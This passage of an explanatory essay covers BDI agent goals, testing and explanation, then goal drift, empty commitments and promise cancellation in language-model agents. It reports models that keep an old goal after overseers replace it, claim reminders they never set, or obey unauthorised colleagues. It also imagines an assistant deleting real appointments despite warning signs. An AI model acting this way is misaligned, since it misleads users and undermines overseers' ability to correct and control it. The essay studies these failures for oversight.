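Other plans after          successes  =  Σ  j!/(j−i)! · f^(i−1) · s     for i = 1 to j
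a failure                  failures   =  j! · f^j
```

Here i is the number of plans the agent tries, the last of which succeeds. The numbers grow quickly when plans contain subgoals, because every way of achieving one subgoal can combine with every way of achieving the next. A plan with k subgoals, each achievable in N ways, can succeed in N^k ways.

The first two trees in the table are artificial, with three levels of goals and the same number of branches everywhere. The third comes from an application that managed business processes at the carmaker Daimler. Its figures assume one action per plan, so they understate the real number of runs.

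| Tree | Goals | Successful runs, one plan only | Successful runs, other plans after a failure | Failed runs, other plans after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan | 21 | 128 | 6.3 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| Three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan | 91 | 1.6 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Daimler workflow | 57 | 294,912 | 9.7 × 10¹¹ | 6.3 × 10¹¹ |

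Ten thousand tests of the smallest tree would cover about one run in 2.5 billion. Many of the possible runs contain an implausible number of failures, but the second tree still has about 9 × 10⁴⁷ runs in which no more than a tenth of the actions fail. Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing a whole BDI system cannot provide assurance that it is correct. Model checking can cover many cases at once, but they judged in 2014 that it was still limited to quite small agent programs.

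Testing looks more practical in a later analysis, *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017), which counts the tests needed to take every branch of the program at least once, instead of following every complete run. The smallest tree needs 141 tests and the second 6,391, and letting the agent try other plans after a failure adds little to these totals. But covering every branch is generally considered a minimum standard, and it can miss faults that depend on what the agent has already done. For example, the plan for booking a hotel room might work as a first choice but leave the meeting with two rooms if the assistant tries it after requesting Room 4.

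Letting an agent try other plans when one fails makes its route harder to predict but its success easier to predict. If each action has an independent 5% chance of failing, the agent in the second tree fails to achieve its main goal 72% of the time when it tries only one plan per goal, and 0.8% of the time when it can try the others. This assumes that another plan is always applicable. If there is a 5% chance at each attempt that no plan applies, the failure rate rises from 0.8% to 12.8%, still far below 72%. Someone who knows that the assistant is looking for a room can therefore be fairly confident that it will find one, without knowing which room or how.

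That confidence is useful only if every way of achieving the goal is acceptable. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic controller that achieves a goal by turning every light at a junction green, which is a success by the program's own measure.

The number of possible runs does not depend on whether the goal is explicit, since an agent with event-triggered plans can also try them one after another. But the most persistent explicit goals increase the number. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that if an agent posts a failed goal again without recording which plans it has tried, the number of possible runs is infinite. The construct Goal(s, P, f) allows infinitely many runs for this reason, since it restarts with the full set of plans.

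### Reading reasons off a goal-plan tree

People who can't inspect every run in advance may at least want to understand the one that happened. Winikoff's 2026 article on contrastive explanations uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. The agent can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, better coffee from the office of a colleague called Ann, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. Ann is out, the agent has money, and it could borrow a colleague's card. It takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there.

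To answer "Why did you take your own card?", a program starts at that action and works through the tree:

| Reason | Kind | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | A goal above the action |
| I had my own card | Belief | A condition for taking it |
| A staff card was available | Belief | The condition for kitchen coffee |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | The false condition that ruled out her coffee |
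| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Preference | An alternative that was open |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | An alternative that was open |

A full explanation of this kind can be tedious, and people often have a particular alternative in mind. If the question is "Why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program leaves out reasons that apply equally to both actions and answers only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. In a test on 1,000 random trees, the typical length of these contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant once the full explanation had more than ten reasons.

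The desires and beliefs in such an explanation come directly from the program, but the preferences should be interpreted more cautiously. The method infers a preference whenever the agent did not use an available alternative. An interpreter that always takes the first applicable plan would produce the same "preference", even if the programmer had ordered the plans arbitrarily. Winikoff notes that programmers can add information about values to the tree, so that the explanation can give a more precise reason.

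### Whether explanations help people

Winikoff tested the explanations on people recruited online. Excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust left 104 of the 161 responses. Each participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about search-and-rescue drones. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none.

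Participants given contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those given full ones, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff had expected explanations to increase both trust and confidence, and suggests that long or complex ones may reduce them.

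When participants compared contrastive and full explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. This answers someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake, but it omits that the first side was ready, which may be why participants preferred the full explanation. Asking users which alternative they have in mind would avoid such mismatches.

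The study measured people's trust and their sense of understanding, but did not ask them to predict what the robot would do next. Because the systems were trustworthy, it also did not test whether an explanation helps people notice a mistake. An explanation that correctly lowered trust in a faulty robot would be useful for control, but would have scored poorly on these measures.

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked which details people find useful. Their 33 participants, all from academic institutions, read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected. In one case, the user asks it to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first. The reason is that it cannot open the door while holding anything. There were six scenarios, and each participant answered at least three, rating six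 kinds of explanation from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

The low score for the high-level goal is the most relevant result here. In the example, the user already knows the goal because they just gave it to the robot, but they don't know the fact about the door, which connects the goal to the action. An explicit goal is probably more informative when the agent adopted it without being asked, but these scenarios involved household tasks the robot was expected to do.

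Participants were also more likely to want an explanation when they were surprised, and each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds by about 3.3. Wang and colleagues therefore propose that a robot keep a list of which actions each user expects after a given action, and explain itself only when it does something not on the list. They implemented this in Jason, but the survey used written scenarios and a picture, so it did not test the method on a working robot.

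### Inferring a goal from behaviour

An observer who cannot read an agent's goals has to infer them from what it does. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, tested how well a neural network can do this. They simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places, for example to eat or attend a class. All the places were open, but a pedestrian might wrongly believe that up to five were closed. Because the researchers had programmed the pedestrians, they knew each one's preferences, beliefs and destination, and used these as labels to train the network on 2,040 walks.

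The network then had to infer the destination of a new walk from the pedestrian's earlier walks and part of the current one. It was right 36% of the time after seeing half the route, compared with about 4% for a random guess. After seeing the complete route, including the destination, it was right only 56% of the time, partly because it averages information from all the steps, which dilutes the last one. A method that assumed pedestrians take nearly the shortest route did about as well at the halfway point, but reached 93% at the end.

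False beliefs were much harder to identify. The network scored 33% on a measure that combines the share of false beliefs it found with the share of its reports that were correct. The low score reflects ambiguous evidence as well as the network's limits, since a pedestrian who walks past a café may dislike it or think it is closed. Outside a simulator, there are usually no correct labels for training either.

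In a BDI program, a reader can look up the agent's goal before the agent acts. This is an advantage as long as the stored goal drives the agent's behaviour, which is less certain for agents built on language models.

The network also illustrates the difference between being able to read a goal and being able to change it. Doering and colleagues edited its estimate of a pedestrian's preferences or beliefs and measured how its prediction changed. Replacing the estimated preference with one for another type of place raised the predicted probability of going there by 14 to 34 percentage points on average, depending on how they constructed the replacement. Marking the pedestrian's destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only about two points. When they gave the simulated pedestrian the same new preference or belief, the network's top prediction matched the pedestrian's new destination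 in only 6–22% of cases.

A user can change what the calendar assistant does by deleting one of its stored goals, whereas editing the network's estimate changes only the observer's prediction, not where the pedestrian walks.

### Changing what an agent pursues

Whether deleting a goal has this effect depends on the rest of the program. Suppose the user removes the subgoal "some hour is free for everyone" because Ben is tired of receiving requests. The assistant still has the goal of booking the meeting, so it may adopt the subgoal again. Under one of the two meanings that van Riemsdijk and colleagues gave to adoption rules, the assistant has the goal whenever the rule's condition is true, so there is nothing to delete. The user would have to change the rule or the belief that makes its condition true.

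A blindly committed assistant is a clearer case of knowledge without control, since the user can read its goal but cannot make the assistant drop it by cancelling the project. A user can also have control without knowing which of several trillion runs the assistant is following, because the user can still stop it between steps if the program accepts the order, although stopping it safely also requires suitable clean-up.

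Predicting an agent's behavior does not always require an explicit goal. Anyone who read the plan that the Sydney aircraft agents used to check progress could predict what they would do at each checkpoint, even if the plan did not state its purpose.

For control, the most useful property to verify may be that once the assistant believes the user has cancelled the meeting, it stops working on the booking, except to clean up, unless the user asks again. Model checking can prove this kind of property because it concerns the assistant's choices given its beliefs. The proof would cover every combination of plans and failures in the model, including those a tester would not think to try. It would not show that the cancellation reaches the assistant or that the clean-up works.

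## Goals in agents built on language models

The interpreter of a BDI program can test and delete a stored goal, but many newer agents have no such interpreter. Instead, a large language model, a neural network trained on text, chooses the next action based on its context, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. To build the calendar assistant this way, a developer would write "keep the user's meetings booked" in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. The model would keep a to-do list, save notes about Ben's diary, and call programs, known as tools, to read or change a calendar.

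In an agent built on a language model, the goal can be a sentence in the model's input. Whether the BDI account still applies depends on what, if anything, makes the model act on that sentence.

### Is a to-do list an intention?

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, maps the three BDI terms onto the parts of such an agent:

| BDI term | Counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
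| Beliefs | World state and memory | Notes on who is free on Tuesday |
| Desires | Goals and constraints from users, alerts and policies | "Keep the meetings booked"; "book no travel before approval" |
| Intentions | Active plans and queued tool calls | Message Ben, then enter the meeting |

Nowaczyk also sets rules for these parts. An adoption filter determines when a possible goal becomes an intention, a monitor checks whether circumstances still support that intention, and a reconsideration policy determines when the agent replans. The model may draft plans and suggest beliefs, but the surrounding program adopts and revises them.

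Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, also find the BDI terms useful for structuring these agents, although they think it fairly clear that language models lack beliefs and desires in the human sense. They point out that telling a model a new fact does not change what it learned in training. If the user mentions that Ben has left the company, the model can use this in the current session, but the assistant must save it to use it the next day. Agiollo and Omicini worry that developers will stop using the BDI terms because models perform well without them, and that this will make agents harder to engineer.

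The opposing view is that the mapping calls something an "intention" when it lacks an intention's main property. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compare ten older architectures with eight general platforms for language-model agents and forty-two specialised systems. They argue that a task field is not a BDI commitment unless the program records why the commitment is still active and which events allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. They also note that a plan or summary in ordinary language has no fixed meaning, since its effect depends on how the model interprets it the next time it is read.

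They list what a proper record would contain. For the assistant, it might be:

```
goal             the project meeting is in every calendar
rationale        the user asked for it on Monday
plan             ask Ben to move; enter the meeting; send invitations
continue while   the user still wants the meeting
reconsider if    a participant drops out
authority        the program may change the plan, but not the goal
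status           active
```

Even this is only text until code checks the conditions and acts on the result. Nowaczyk's filters, monitors and policies would do that, so the two views largely agree on what a good design needs. They differ on whether the parts should have BDI names without that code. Fan and Lan find prototypes that implement some of these rules, but no reusable design that combines them all. Their grading is provisional and was done by one person.

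Some recent designs supply part of what is missing. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that stores each pending intention with an objective, an optional activation condition and references to the observations behind it. The intention stays pending even if nobody mentions it again, and a controller protects those observations when it clears older material. This record has no failure condition. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes a stack of intentions in which each entry names a condition for success and one for failure. A setback counts as neither success nor failure, so a failed plan remains distinct from a failed goal. But these rules are instructions in ordinary language, so a model still has to judge whether a condition is true.

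### A BDI interpreter that reads plain language

A hybrid agent keeps the BDI cycle and uses language models for some of its steps. Bădică and colleagues describe one called NatBDI, which stores beliefs and plans as sentences. Applied to the calendar assistant, it would work like this:

1. The assistant turns what it observes into sentences and stores them as beliefs, such as "Ben is seeing a client on Tuesday at ten".
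2. To book the meeting, the interpreter looks through plans that developers have written in a restricted form of English. One of them is for cases where "a participant is busy at the proposed time".
3. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compares the beliefs with this condition. It judges that someone who is seeing a client is busy.
4. The interpreter selects the plan, and the assistant asks Ben to move his engagement.
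5. If no plan's condition follows from the beliefs, the assistant takes an action chosen by a policy that it has learned by trial and error.

In AgentSpeak, the programmer would have to anticipate the exact form of the fact about Ben. NatBDI removes this requirement, but a wrong judgement in step 3 starts the wrong plan, and nobody can predict the action in step 5 by reading the plan library.

Designers can also give the model a larger role. Bădică and colleagues say that ChatBDI, which builds on Jason, uses a language model to update beliefs and select intentions. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which adds language-model calls to the ASTRA platform, describes ChatBDI only as an interface between people and BDI agents. A model that selects intentions can directly change what the agent commits to, whereas an interface can do so only by misreporting what someone said.

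There is little evidence that a BDI interpreter improves on a language model alone. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) evaluated a hybrid agent for training child-helpline staff. Adding language-model components to the agent's BDI rules made it more believable and improved trainees' attitudes, but this does not show whether the rules improve on a language model alone. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gave language-model agents explicit beliefs and a way to simulate actions. The combination helped in every case tested, but it did not include a BDI interpreter or stored goals, so it supports only the belief component of BDI.

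Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tested a store of commitments directly. In this system, which plays simple video games, ordinary code holds the plan and the language model can only make proposals. The agent never abandoned the plan when the store was on, but when it was off, the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step that could be scored. This difference is unsurprising, because with the store off, the code worked out the plan but did not show it to the model, which could hardly have followed it. No version completed a level in any of 52 runs. The results show that the store controls what the agent does, but they provide no evidence that this control is useful.

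### Goal drift

An agent that starts with the right goal may move away from it over a long task. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of its portfolio. The model then received news articles and emails meant to push it towards the other goal, but none contained an order to change. If the agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its assigned goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

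All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting.

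In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a more explicit prompt, running each stock-trading test ten times. Their score is the share of the current portfolio that serves the wrong goal, assuming the agent has invested everything. An agent's score can therefore return to zero after a lapse, which makes the scores hard to compare with those from the earlier experiment.

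| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Thirty steps under pressure | Only GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted noticeably |
| Ten steps after taking over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered |
| Ten steps after taking over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal | Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift |
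| Ten steps after the experimenters replaced the goal in the system prompt | Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once |

The last test is the most relevant to control. The experimenters in effect deleted one stored goal and added another, but two models kept acting as before. The old goal was no longer in the prompt, but the context still contained fifteen steps of work towards it. In the test with a temporary goal, most models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the stocks that served the old one. An explanation based on their stated goal would have been correct but would have poorly reflected what they did.

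In a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered after taking over from a drifting agent. The effect therefore depends on the task. It may also differ in current models, since the newest ones tested date from 2025.

Agents can also drift from their goals without outside pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching a topic after finding what they need, because a temporary subgoal has replaced the task as their goal. In a language such as CAN, the subgoal's success condition would end the search if the programmer had written a suitable one.

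Agents can also hold on to a goal for too long. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, gave four models fifty planning tasks, ten of which were impossible. A hidden formal model of each task checked every action. Across 1,800 runs with various prompts and designs, the systems recognised an impossible task less than 10% of the time. Even a single-minded BDI agent drops an intention once it no longer believes success is possible, but that rule doesn't help an agent that never stops believing it can succeed. The models included older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the figure does not measure how well the best current systems perform.

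### Promises that nothing will carry out

An assistant that runs only when the user writes to it cannot keep a promise like "I'll remind you at nine." Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call this an empty commitment. They tested for such promises with 293 requests for reminders, alerts, callbacks and the like. They also counted two related failures: claiming to have set a reminder that does not exist, and promising one without using an available scheduling tool.

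Four small models with publicly available weights failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it explained that it could not do what the user asked. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. The judging system flagged too many failures in the small models, but their failure rate was still at least 31.5% after Tang and colleagues made the most generous allowance for its errors.

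Three remedies had different effects on the small models. The table gives changes in percentage points:

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can remember | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

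Rewriting works best, but it only corrects what the assistant tells the user. The user learns there will be no reminder, even when the assistant could have set one.

In a BDI program, a plan can send the promise and then post the reminder as a goal, so that both belong to one intention. A careless programmer could still write a plan that only sends the message, but anyone can find this mistake by reading the plan. A language model, by contrast, may adopt the goal along with the promise in one conversation and only send the message in the next.

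### Who may release an agent from a promise?

Cohen and Levesque let an agent drop a goal when it believes the reason for the goal is gone, for instance because the user no longer wants the meeting. They do not specify whose word the agent should accept about this, which becomes a practical problem when an assistant serves a whole team. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied an assistant that promises Alice it will book a room once the agenda is final. Someone then tells it not to bother. Alice, or anyone she has named to decide, may release the assistant from its promise, but a colleague or her manager may do so only if the operator's policy allows it.

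The six models made two opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, acknowledged Alice's cancellation but booked the room anyway in 69% of runs. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, never did this, but they dropped the promise when a colleague directly told them to in 89% and 83% of runs. Some of those cases were probably ordinary forgetting, since in 31% and 17% of runs the two models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled.

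A paragraph stating who may cancel largely corrected the larger models, which began to check with Alice. It did not stop smaller ones from carrying out cancelled promises. Wei and colleagues then gave five of the models a ledger in which to record each promise, the person it was owed to and its current status:

| Model | Carried out a cancelled promise: no ledger | With ledger | Fully correct: policy only | Policy and ledger |
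|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 44% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 63% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 4% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 24% | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 0% | 49% | 83% |

The first two columns of figures give results without the policy, for cancellations by Alice or the person she had named. The gain in the last column is clear only for GPT-6 Luna, because the uncertainty ranges overlap for the other models.

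This is better evidence for explicit commitments than Arjmandi's experiment, because the ledger changed whether the agent did the right thing. It also supports Fan and Lan's view that a record needs rules. Without the policy, the models recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on them. A record that included who was owed the promise but not the promise's status made some models worse. It still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it, and Gemma carried out 74% of cancelled promises instead of 53%.

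### The written goal and the goal the model pursues

Suppose a developer tests the calendar assistant by asking it to free an hour for a meeting. Its prompt describes the office as simulated, but a configuration error has connected it to the real calendars. The assistant receives signs that the office is real, such as a puzzled message from Ben, but keeps deleting appointments.

The assistant may have failed to reconsider a goal. The task was acceptable only in a simulation, so signs that the office was real should have prompted a review, much as an important event triggers the override in Bratman's design. But the fault may have come earlier, in the assistant's beliefs. If the model never concluded that the calendars were real, a rule telling it to stop if they were real would not have stopped it. A separate program that blocked access to the real calendars would not have depended on the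 model's judgement.

The text of a prompt cannot establish which goal a language model is pursuing. A BDI interpreter selects plans by matching them to a stored goal, so the goal has a known effect on what the agent does. In a language model, the written goal is one input among many, and training determines how much weight it has. Arike and colleagues therefore describe only the model's behaviour, not its internal processes. Their experiments concern goals given in prompts, not goals a model may have acquired in training.

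The same drift can have different causes. GPT-5-mini drifted under a vaguer prompt but consistently stopped once Menon and colleagues specified that the goal covered stocks it already held, which suggests that it had misunderstood the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently followed the user when the system prompt set profit as the goal and a user asked for lower emissions, although it could switch goals when the system prompt changed. Menon and colleagues suggest that it may have been trying to help the user, or may have recognised that it was in a test.

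An observer has to infer such tendencies from behaviour, as Doering and colleagues' network inferred where a pedestrian was going. Giving a model opposite goals in otherwise similar tests can help reveal them. Arike and colleagues' models drifted further from their assigned goal when told to maximise profits than when told to minimise emissions. A preference for low emissions acquired in training would explain the difference, but so would more persuasive messages in favour of the environment.
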